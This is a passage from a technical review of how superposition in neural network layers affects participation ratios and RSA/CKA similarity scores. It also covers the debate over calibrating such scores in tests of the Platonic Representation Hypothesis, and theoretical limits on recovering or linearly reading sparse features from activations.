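Let the entries of the encoding matrix $A$ be independent normal draws with mean zero and variance $1/m$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features. The activations $y=Az$ have covariance $C=A\Sigma A^\top$. Their participation ratio is $(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2/\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. On average, $\mathrm{tr}\,C$ equals $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. The quantity $\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of $C$. Each of the $m(m-1)$ off-diagonal entries has an expected square of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/m^2$, and each of the $m$ diagonal entries has one of $[(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)]/m^2$.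 Together they give

$$\mathrm E\big[\mathrm{tr}(C^2)\big]=\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)+\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{m}.$$

Dividing by $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2$ and ignoring the small correction to the first term leaves

$$\frac1{\mathrm{PR}(y)}\;\approx\;\frac1{\mathrm{PR}(z)}+\frac1m .$$

This is the earlier law with unlimited inputs and $m$ in place of $Q$. The layer's units act like a sample from an infinite set of random mixtures. In a layer of 100 units, the measured participation ratio is about 91 when the features' participation ratio is 1,000, and about 99 when it is 10,000.

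The ceiling matters only when the measured participation ratio is close to it. If a layer of 4,096 units has a participation ratio of 200 after correction for the number of inputs, the formula gives 210 for the features. Under random encoding, a participation ratio far below the number of units means that the features themselves vary in few dimensions.

If every unit were an independent random mixture, the corrected estimator could recover $\mathrm{PR}(z)$ near the ceiling without isolating any features, because averaging over distinct units would remove the $1/m$ term just as it removes $1/Q$ in a brain recording. This is an inference from the estimator's assumptions, since Chun and colleagues treat a network's units as the whole population and don't consider this use.

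The precision would depend on the number of inputs. A sample of $P$ inputs and $m$ units contains about $P^2m^2/4$ genuine rectangles. If $\mathrm{PR}(z)$ is very large, their products are almost random, and the average has an error of about $2/(Pm)$, while its true value is $1/\mathrm{PR}(z)$. The relative error is therefore roughly $2\,\mathrm{PR}(z)/(Pm)$. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units, that is about 20% for a feature dimensionality of 10,000 and 200% for 100,000. More inputs would reduce the relative error, but not below about $2/m$, which is 2% for 100 units. These figures assume normally distributed features and no noise, so sparse features would probably need more inputs.

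Using more inputs doesn't correct errors caused by a non-random encoding. Five uncorrelated features with equal variance, encoded in the directions of a regular pentagon, like those in Levine's example, have a participation ratio of 5. The two units that encode them are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the activations have a participation ratio of 2. The denominator of the corrected estimator is the average squared covariance between distinct units, which is zero here, so the estimate is infinite. The pentagon spreads the features more evenly than random directions would, which raises the estimate as extra dimensions would.

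The same weakness appears in any layer when its activations are rotated. Rotation leaves $\mathrm{PR}(y)$ unchanged, but it changes the covariances between units and therefore the corrected value. If we rotate the layer onto its principal axes, these covariances vanish and the estimate is infinite again, although the features and the geometry haven't changed. The estimate is meaningful only if the units resemble independent draws, which training doesn't guarantee. When $\mathrm{PR}(y)$ is near its ceiling, even small departures from this assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. With 100 units and a true dimensionality of 10,000, a $\mathrm{PR}(y)$ that is 1% too low gives an estimate of about 4,900, and one that is 1% too high gives about a million.

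Even an accurate $\mathrm{PR}(z)$ would not be a count of features. It equals $n$ only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose a layer encodes 1,000 independent features, each either absent or present at strength 1. If 100 of them occur on 10% of inputs and the other 900 on 0.1%, the rare ones contribute little variance, and the participation ratio is 121. Correlation lowers it as well. For $n$ features of equal variance with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair,

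$$\mathrm{PR}(z)=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2},$$

so a correlation of just 0.05 reduces 1,000 features to a participation ratio of 286.

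## How does superposition distort similarity scores?

Two networks can encode exactly the same features and still get an RSA or CKA score near zero, because each network mixes the features into its units differently and the scores are computed from the mixtures. Liu and colleagues derived the size of this effect for RSA, linear CKA and linear regression.

### Comparing two tables of overlaps

Suppose networks $a$ and $b$ encode the same $n$ features, with activations $A_az$ and $A_bz$ and Gram matrices $G_a$ and $G_b$. The proof treats RSA as a correlation between inner products. It assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

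For two different inputs $i$ and $j$, the similarity in network $a$ is $z_i^\top G_az_j$. These similarities average to zero over pairs, so the covariance between the two networks' similarities is the average of their product:

$$\mathrm E\big[(z_i^\top G_az_j)(z_j^\top G_bz_i)\big]=\mathrm E\big[z_i^\top G_a\,\mathrm E[z_jz_j^\top]\,G_bz_i\big]=\mathrm E\big[z_i^\top G_aG_bz_i\big]=\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b).$$

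The inner average $\mathrm E[z_jz_j^\top]$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Under the assumptions it is the identity, so it drops out, and the last step uses the same fact for input $i$. Replacing $b$ with $a$ gives a variance of $\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)$. With many inputs, the score therefore approaches

$$\mathrm{RSA}\;\to\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}} .$$

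$\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $G_a$ and $G_b$, so the limit is the cosine similarity between the two tables of overlaps, each flattened into a vector. Linear CKA has the same limit. Centring changes nothing when the features have mean zero, and the only extra products CKA includes are those that pair an input with itself, whose share vanishes as the number of inputs grows.

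Two networks with the same features score 1 only if their feature directions overlap in the same pattern, as they do when one encoding is a rotation of the other. In Levine's pentagon, which encodes five features in two units, neighbouring directions overlap by $\cos72°\approx0.309$ and the others by $\cos144°\approx-0.809$. Suppose a second network also uses a pentagon but places the features around it in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, so that neighbours in one network are never neighbours in the other. Multiplying each off-diagonal overlap in one network by the corresponding overlap in the other then always gives $0.309\cdot(-0.809)=-0.25$. These 20 products add up to −5 and the five diagonal products add up to 5, so the score is 0, even though the second network encodes the features just as well as the first and differs only in which feature is at which corner.

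### Two random encodings

Trained networks rarely have encodings this simple, so Liu and colleagues calculate the score for two unrelated random encodings. They draw the entries of $A_a$ and $A_b$ independently, with mean zero and variance $1/m$. Each feature direction then has a length of about 1, and two directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$, with either sign.

In $\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)$, the diagonal entries contribute about $n$. The off-diagonal entries contribute nothing on average, because the overlap of two features in one network is unrelated to their overlap in the other. In $\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)$, each overlap multiplies itself, so all of the roughly $n^2$ off-diagonal entries add about $1/m$. The score is therefore about

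$$\frac{n}{n+n^2/m}=\frac{m}{m+n} .$$

With 1,000 features, this is 0.33 for two networks of 500 units and 0.09 for two networks of 100 units. Two networks with no features in common would score 0, so at 100 units, networks with identical features score only slightly higher than networks with unrelated ones.

The formula gives 0.5 when $m=n$, even though such a layer is not in superposition. Random directions overlap whether or not the layer has enough dimensions for them all to be perpendicular, and RSA and CKA fall whenever the two networks' overlaps differ.

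Linear regression behaves differently in this respect. The best linear prediction of $y^b$ from $y^a$ has weights $\hat W=A_bA_a^\top(A_aA_a^\top)^{-1}$, and Liu and colleagues derive the fraction of variance it explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[(A_b-\hat WA_a)^\top(A_b-\hat WA_a)\big]}{\mathrm{tr}(A_b^\top A_b)} .$$

The matrix $\hat WA_a$ is $A_b$ with each row projected onto the $m$-dimensional row space of $A_a$. For unrelated random encodings, projecting from $n$ dimensions to $m$ keeps $m/n$ of the squared length on average, so $R^2$ is about $m/n$. With 100 units and 1,000 features, $R^2$ is about 0.10, close to the RSA score. With 1,000 units, it is 1, because regression can invert the mixing once there are as many units as features.

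### Simulations and rank inversion

Liu and colleagues checked the formulas on 16,384 simulated inputs with 1,000 features. They drew every feature uniformly between 0 and 1 and set all but the $k$ largest to zero, with $k$ ranging from 2 to 64. They varied the number of units from 0.2 to 5 times $k\ln(n/k)$, the scale at which compressed sensing can begin to recover sparse features exactly, and averaged over 200 pairs of random encodings for each setting. The predicted and simulated scores agreed closely for RSA, CKA and regression, even though the simulated features were never negative and so violated the assumption of mean zero.

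The formula implies the following RSA and CKA scores over that range.

| Active features per input | Units at $k\ln(n/k)$ | Score there | Score with 5 times as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 39 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 176 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Although the recovery threshold may differ from $k\ln(n/k)$ by a constant factor, very sparse features can be fully recoverable from two networks whose activations have almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. Sparsity matters only because sparser features can be recovered from fewer units; it does not appear in the score formula.

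Superposition can also make CKA rank pairs of networks incorrectly. Liu and colleagues measured CKA between two networks that had 1,000 features each and shared 70% to 100% of them. They fixed the first network at $3k\ln(1000/k)$ units and varied the second from a third of that size to the same size. Some pairs with partial overlap scored higher than a pair that shared all its features but had a more compressed second network.

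The size of this inversion follows from the same reasoning as before. If the networks share a fraction $u$ of their $l$ features, only the shared features contribute to the numerator, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\;\approx\;\frac{u}{\sqrt{(1+l/m_a)(1+l/m_b)}} .$$

When 5% of features are active, the first network has about 450 units. A second network with 150 units that shares all of the first network's features gets a CKA score of 0.20, while one with 450 units that shares only 70% of them gets 0.22. The network that shares fewer features would therefore score as the better match, regardless of how many inputs the investigator used.

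### Preserved distances and low scores

Under the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random encoding approximately preserves distances, but RSA depends on differences among similarities, which can be smaller than the encoding's error. The following calculation extends Liu and colleagues' case to features with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and compares the activations with the features.

For different inputs, the true similarity $z_i^\top z_j$ has variance $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, taking the features to have mean zero. A random encoding adds an error that is uncorrelated with the true similarity and has a variance of about $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/m$. The correlation between the measured and true similarity matrices is the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the measured ones. Since $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the participation ratio of the features,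 this comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)+(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/m}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{PR}(z)/m}} .$$

With 100 units, the typical error is 10% of the product of the two vectors' lengths. The true similarities are typically $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(z)}$ of that product. If $\mathrm{PR}(z)$ is 20, they are about 22% of it, and the correlation between true and estimated similarities is 0.91. If $\mathrm{PR}(z)$ is 1,000, they are about 3%, and the correlation is 0.30. The error is the same size in both cases, but the true similarities vary less in the second.

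Two networks with $m$ units each and independent encodings have independent errors, so the correlation between their similarity matrices is the square of this value, $m/(m+\mathrm{PR}(z))$. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, $\mathrm{PR}(z)=n$ and the result is again $m/(m+n)$.

In the sparsest simulation, each input has two active features out of 1,000. Only about 0.4% of pairs of inputs share a feature, and their cosine similarity is usually about 0.5. The other 99.6% have a similarity of 0. Encoding the inputs in 62 units adds a typical error of 0.13 to each pair's similarity. A shared feature is still easy to detect, but so few pairs have one that almost all of the variation across the full set of pairs is error, and the similarity score between two networks is only 0.06.

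A measure that uses only each input's closest neighbours would do much better here. Among 16,384 inputs, about 65 share a feature with any given input, while error alone raises only about one unrelated input to a similarity of 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove their theorems only for linear metrics and leave neighbour-based metrics to future work, though they expect linear projections to preserve local neighbourhoods better than global distances.

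Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, prove that if the noise and the overlaps between feature directions are small enough, two inputs are close in a network roughly when they share more than some number of features. Networks with the same features then largely agree on neighbourhoods, even if their global geometries differ. The condition covers the worst case and is hard to satisfy. The sparse autoencoders used to measure overlaps have 16,384 directions and allow 128 active features. With that many active features, no two directions could overlap by more than about 1/128, which is geometrically impossible for 16,384 directions in fewer than about 8,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore explains why neighbourhoods can survive, but it can't guarantee that they do in layers of ordinary width.

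### Related encodings and correlated features

Trained networks may not have independent encodings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with similar inductive biases may arrange their features in similar ways, and that neurons in the visual systems of different animals, and even different species, have strikingly similar preferences. If the overlaps in two networks have correlation $c$, the off-diagonal entries add about $cn^2/m$ to the numerator, and the expected score becomes

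$$\frac{m+cn}{m+n} .$$

For 1,000 features in 100 units, a correlation of 0.5 raises the score from 0.09 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues call independent random encodings a worst case. That is probably true for trained networks, but the reordered pentagons show that lower scores are possible.

Correlations between features also raise the score, because they lower $\mathrm{PR}(z)$. For 1,000 features with a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, two networks of 100 units with independent encodings would score 0.26. Features that occur together may also lead different networks to learn similar overlaps, which would raise the score further. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold for real feature statistics but have not measured the effect.

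Under independent random encoding, an investigator can estimate the expected deflation without knowing any features. The earlier law $1/\mathrm{PR}(y)\approx1/\mathrm{PR}(z)+1/m$ turns the expected score for two networks with the same features into

$$\frac{m}{m+\mathrm{PR}(z)}\;\approx\;1-\frac{\mathrm{PR}(y)}{m} .$$

If two layers of 4,096 units each have a participation ratio of 200, the expected score is 0.95. Superposition can then distort RSA or CKA scores only slightly, even if the layers encode 100,000 features. The distortion is serious only when the activations fill a large fraction of the available dimensions.

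However, even a similarity score that is not deflated by superposition doesn't measure how many features two networks share. Suppose the earlier layer, with 100 common features and 900 rare ones, is compared with a second network that has the same common features but 900 different rare ones. The networks share only a tenth of their features, yet similarity matrices computed directly from the features, without any mixing, correlate at 0.999.

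### Bias from recording few neurons

Recording only some of a brain region's neurons lowers CKA by almost the same formula. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied the version of CKA that already corrects for a limited number of inputs. Its expected value is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\right)}} ,$$

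where $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the complete populations and $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons.

The bias comes from the denominator of CKA. The numerator compares different neurons from the two populations, so their sampling errors cancel on average. Each factor in the denominator compares a recording with itself, so its errors are squared and add up, as in the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues correct these factors in the same way as the participation ratio, by averaging over distinct neurons.

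In one test, two simulated populations of neurons respond to a 300-dimensional input through random normal weights. The populations represent the input the same way, so the true CKA is 1. With 200 neurons from each, the formula predicts a CKA of 0.40, and simulations confirmed the predicted bias. The new estimator recovered a value close to 1 even with few neurons.

These neurons are mathematically a random encoding of 300 features in 200 units, so the formula matches the one for superposition. With a brain recording, however, the goal is to estimate the score for the whole population, and recording more neurons would bring the estimate closer to it. In an artificial network, the low score is correct for the activations but underestimates how similar the features are.

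As with the participation ratio, the correction works on a complete artificial layer only if the layer's units resemble independent random mixtures. For the reordered pentagons, the numerator and denominator of the corrected score are both zero. A brain region may also be in superposition itself, and correcting for the missing neurons would then give the score for the full population, which superposition may still have lowered.

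*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains how the loss of measured similarity is distributed across a population's principal patterns, the eigenvectors of its similarity matrix. With few neurons, high-variance patterns survive, but a pattern that accounts for little variance mixes with many others, and its sample version bears almost no relation to the original. Two models that match a brain region equally well can therefore lose very different amounts of measured similarity.

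This can also reverse rankings. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain region and two models, one that matched the region's three strongest patterns and one that matched the next three more closely. The second model had the higher true score on a form of canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well the ten strongest patterns in each system line up. With 30 sampled neurons and 200 stimuli, the first model scored higher. This reversal occurs because the models match different patterns, so using the same number of neurons for both does not prevent it. The rank inversion of Liu and colleagues results instead from a difference in compression.

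To correct the scores, Kang and colleagues assume that the population's eigenvalues decay as a power law, estimate the rate of decay from the sample, and calculate how far each pattern should have blurred. They then search for the true overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, the method gave estimates near 1 from about 20 neurons. They also applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from the visual area V2. The estimated similarities between V2 and various models were consistently higher than the raw scores, as the theory predicts, but the true values are unknown and the size of the correction depends on the assumed power law.

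### Why larger models look more alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes images and the other text. The main evidence came from pairs of images and captions. For each pair, Huh and colleagues found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two sets shared. The overlap rose with the language model's capability, but CKA showed only a very weak trend.

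Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may look more alike because they compress their features less. Their formula supports this only if the number of units, $m$, grows faster than $\mathrm{PR}(z)$. If a model with twice as many units also represents twice as many dimensions of features, $m/(m+\mathrm{PR}(z))$ stays the same.

Bangachev and colleagues offer some evidence for less compression in models with more dimensions. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 directions on the representations of 30 models. The directions overlapped less in the models with more dimensions, but the original activation vectors did not become closer to perpendicular. The smaller overlap is consistent with less compression, but random directions also overlap less in higher dimensions. Because the number of directions was fixed, the result also doesn't show whether larger models encode more features.

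*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues instead that the trend in global scores is mostly an artefact. When the number of inputs is limited, ordinary CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and this chance level tends to be higher for wider layers. Researchers also often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

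To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle the inputs of one model so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's, recompute the score each time, and take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if the observed score $s$ is below $\tau$. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they recompute the maximum after every shuffle.

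Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 image–text pairs. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on a global geometry. They say the global trend largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 is still evidence of convergence, though weaker.

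Bangachev and colleagues object that the theory behind the chance level uses random matrices, whereas real representations are highly structured. Their objection applies to Gröger and colleagues' derivation but not to their calibration, which shuffles the real activations and keeps their structure.

A more serious objection comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the average CKA over all shuffles of $P$ inputs is

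$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_a\,\mathrm{PR}_b}}{P-1} ,$$

where $\mathrm{PR}_a$ and $\mathrm{PR}_b$ are the participation ratios measured on those inputs. For two layers with a participation ratio of 200 and 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives 0.20. For the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, chance gives $10/1023$, or about 0.01, in every layer.

The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a larger model raises the best score from 0.40 to 0.45 but raises the highest threshold from 0.10 to 0.25. The calibrated score then falls from 0.33 to 0.27, even if the threshold for the best-matching layers has not changed.

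Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models against 17 vision models. The table gives the correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of taking a maximum, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. Calibration also barely changed the trends for a version of CKA with a chance level of zero.

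This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it in favour of Huh and colleagues. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results for both CKA and neighbour overlap also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length, and with this preparation the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

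Agreement on neighbours is also weak in absolute terms. In Shi and colleagues' tests on captioned photographs, the median overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours was 0.091 with 256 images and only 0.0085 with 16,384, though both values exceed chance. In a larger set, an image's tenth and eleventh neighbours are at more similar distances from it, so smaller differences between the models can swap them. Either superposition errors or real differences in the features could cause these swaps.

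Calibration sets the score for unrelated representations to zero, but it does not correct for superposition, so networks with the same features can still score well below 1. Participation ratios could help to show whether CKA rises with model size because of less compression or a higher chance level. For example, two layers of 4,096 units, each with a participation ratio of 200 measured on 1,024 inputs, have a chance level of 0.20. Correcting for the number of inputs raises the participation ratio to about 249, so two such layers with the same features and independent random encodings should score about 0.94 on a version of CKA without the chance bias. Doubling the width at a fixed participation ratio would raise that expected score only to 0.97, while doubling the measured participation ratio at a fixed width would raise the chance level to 0.39. For layers like these, less compression could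 explain only a small rise in CKA with model size, but a higher chance level could explain a large one.

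## What can activations alone not reveal about the features?

The formulas for random encodings predict how much superposition lowers a participation ratio or a similarity score. To use them, an investigator has to know that the feature directions are close to random. Activation statistics alone cannot establish this, because different features in different directions can produce the same statistics.

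Covariance is the simplest case. If the features $z$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the activations $y=Az$ have covariance $C=A\Sigma A^\top$. We can estimate $C$ with enough inputs, but many pairs of $A$ and $\Sigma$ give the same $C$.

### Two features or three

Suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1, and their activations are uncorrelated, so $C$ is the identity matrix. The layer might encode two uncorrelated features of variance 1 along the perpendicular directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It might also encode three uncorrelated features of variance $\frac23$ along directions 120° apart. Each feature contributes its variance times $a_ka_k^\top$, and the three contributions add up to

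$$\frac23\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\frac14&-\frac{\sqrt3}4\\-\frac{\sqrt3}4&\frac34\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\frac14&\frac{\sqrt3}4\\\frac{\sqrt3}4&\frac34\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The participation ratio of the activations is 2 for both layers, although that of the features is 2 for one layer and 3 for the other. Any other measure computed from the covariance alone also has the same value for both. As with Levine's pentagon, any larger number of equally spaced directions with suitably smaller variances would also give the identity matrix.

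If the features are normally distributed with mean zero, covariance determines the whole distribution, so the two layers produce identically distributed activations. No statistic computed from those activations can distinguish two features from three, however many inputs the investigator has.

### Lines of points

Sparsity makes the two arrangements distinguishable. Suppose each feature is zero on 95% of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative. With two features, 97% of the inputs that have any active feature have exactly one, and with three features, 95% do. When only one feature is active, the activation vector lies on the line through the origin in that feature's direction. A plot of the activations would therefore show two lines at right angles or three lines at 60° to one another.

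Statistics based on higher powers can locate these lines, but fourth powers are not always enough. The fourth cumulant measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a normal distribution's. For activations projected onto a direction at angle $\theta$, it is proportional to $\sum_k\cos^4(\theta-\theta_k)$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle of feature $k$. With two perpendicular features, this sum is 1 along each feature and ½ halfway between them, so the features lie at its peaks. With three features 120° apart, the sum is $\frac98$ in every direction. This rules out two perpendicular features, but locating the three lines requires sixth powers.

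Even if we know exactly which line each feature's direction lies along, activations don't determine the feature's scale. Doubling a feature's strength and halving the length of its direction leaves every activation unchanged. In the layer with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, inputs 1 and 3 each contain one feature at strength 5 and are 7.07 apart in feature space. If we halve the length of the third direction, the strength of feature 3 becomes 10 and the distance becomes 11.2. Researchers usually avoid this problem by giving every direction a length of 1, but feature distances then depend on that convention.

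Lines or clusters also don't prove that the network computes with the corresponding features. An essay from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a hypothetical space in which the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. A method that looks for sparse features might find "blue" and "boat" in this space, even if the network used only the distances.

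### Recovery when the directions are known

Even if the investigator knows $A$, infinitely many feature vectors fit each activation vector when there are more features than units. Compressed sensing, a field that developed around 2006, shows that sparsity can identify the right one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) restate its central theorem for neural networks in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*. They write $d$ for the number of units and $m$ for the number of features, where this report uses $m$ and $n$.

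The theorem concerns feature vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries. If the number of units is of order $k\log(n/k)$, there is an encoding matrix $A$ that allows every such vector to be recovered exactly from its activations $y$. The recovered vector is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\sum_i|z'_i|$, among all vectors $z'$ that satisfy $Az'=y$. Random matrices with the restricted isometry property are suitable.

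The three-feature layer is too small for the rule to work on every input. The activation vector for input 3 is $(3,4)$, which could come from feature 3 at strength 5 or from features 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 4. The sums are 5 and 7, so the rule correctly gives feature 3. Input 4 has activations $(5,5)$ and contains features 1 and 2, each at strength 5, for a sum of 10. But feature 1 at 1.25 and feature 3 at 6.25 produce the same activations with a sum of only 7.5, so the rule gives the wrong features. The estimated feature distance between inputs 3 and 4 would be 1.8, while the true distance is 8.66.

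Ruling out such errors would require more units. If some set of $2k$ feature directions is linearly dependent, two different $k$-sparse vectors share an activation vector, and no method can tell them apart from that vector. Guaranteed recovery therefore requires at least $2k$ units, which is four when inputs have two active features. It also requires exact activations and a known $A$, whereas sparse autoencoders must learn the directions from the activations.

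### Linear readout

The next layer of a network can't solve an optimisation problem for each input. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, $y=Az$, from linear access, which requires a fixed probe vector $b_i$ for each feature such that

$$|b_i^\top y-z_i|<\varepsilon$$

for every $k$-sparse $z$ with entries between −1 and 1. Since $b_i^\top y=\sum_jz_j\,b_i^\top a_j$, every other active feature interferes with the reading unless its direction is perpendicular to the probe.

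They prove that a number of units of order $k^2\log n$ suffices for any fixed $\varepsilon$. The proof uses each feature's own direction as its probe and sets every entry of $A$ to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random. All directions then have length 1. With

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln n+\ln\frac1p\right)$$

units, all overlaps between different directions are smaller than $\mu$ with probability at least $1-p$. Choosing $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ keeps the combined interference from $k$ active features below $\varepsilon$.

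No choice of directions and probes can reduce the number of units much further. Garg and colleagues show that linear access requires at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk$ units, provided that $\varepsilon$ exceeds $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/n}$. The table evaluates these expressions for a million features with ten active, omitting constant factors.

| Type of recovery | Expression | Value |
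|---|---|---|
| Any method, sufficient | $k\ln(n/k)$ | 115 |
| Linear readout, necessary | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(n/k)$ | 500 |
| Linear readout, sufficient | $k^2\ln n$ | 1,382 |

The constants can be large. For an error below 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, the construction in the proof needs about 24,500 units. That is still far fewer than a million. For a fixed number of active features, $n$ can grow exponentially with the number of units.

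The lower bound comes from the matrix $B^\top A$, whose entries are the responses of each probe to each feature direction. Its rank is at most $m$, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every subset of about $n/(4k)$ features and find that, if $m$ is too small, each subset contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond this strongly to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign, so if those $k$ features are active together, their interference adds up to more than $\varepsilon$.

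Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't change the order of the bound. If a unit's output exceeds a threshold exactly when a feature is present, its weighted sum already separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it.

The factor of $k^2$ arises because readout must succeed on every possible combination of $k$ features. On a typical input, positive and negative interference partly cancel, leaving an error of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. About 1,300 random units would be enough to read all million features in the table to within 0.5 on roughly 99% of inputs with ten randomly chosen active features. A network that makes occasional errors could therefore store many more features than the worst-case theorem allows.

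### Accurate readout with distorted distances

The construction behind the upper bound also preserves geometry. If two inputs each have $k$ features at strength 1, at most $k^2$ overlaps affect the inner product, and each overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$. Their total is therefore below $k\varepsilon$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the squared length of each feature vector.

A network can also read features accurately when their directions overlap strongly. Suppose the earlier layer encoded only features 1 and 3, along $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The probe $(1,-0.75)$ gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 3, and $(0,1.25)$ does the opposite. The cosine between the feature directions is 0.6, but readout is perfect because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

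Garg and colleagues extend this to layers in superposition. They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_n$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, and set

$$a_i=c_i+\lambda a^*,\qquad b_i=c_i+\lambda b^* .$$

With $\lambda=3$, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's own direction and its probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. The probes still work if the layer has enough units, because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular. Two inputs with ten active features each and none in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Centring would fully remove the shared component only if every input had the same number of active features. High similarity between activations therefore doesn't imply shared features, even when the next layer can read every feature correctly.

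This arrangement requires long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and readout errors are small, each probe must nearly align with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. An investigator who knows only that features are linearly readable can't assume either the alignment or the near-perpendicularity.

### Changes of coordinates

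The angles between features also depend on the coordinates of the activation space. When Cain multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix $D$ and compensates in the next layer, the Gram matrix changes from $A^\top A$ to $A^\top D^\top DA$. In the three-feature layer,

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

makes features 1 and 3 perpendicular, but features 1 and 2, which were perpendicular, now have a cosine of −0.51. Some choice of $D$ can remove the overlaps among any $m$ linearly independent directions, though never among all $n$.

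Cain tested how the effect grows by applying increasingly strong transformations to a small image network. When $D$ stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour, but all the network's predictions stayed the same.

Cain suggests that residual pathways and normalisation layers might limit this freedom in larger networks, but did not test them. For common components, one can work out which changes preserve both the function and the architecture.

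| Activations | Permitted changes | Effect on distances |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a purely linear readout | Any invertible matrix | Can change |
| Outputs of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero | Reordering units and scaling each by a positive factor | Can change through the scaling |
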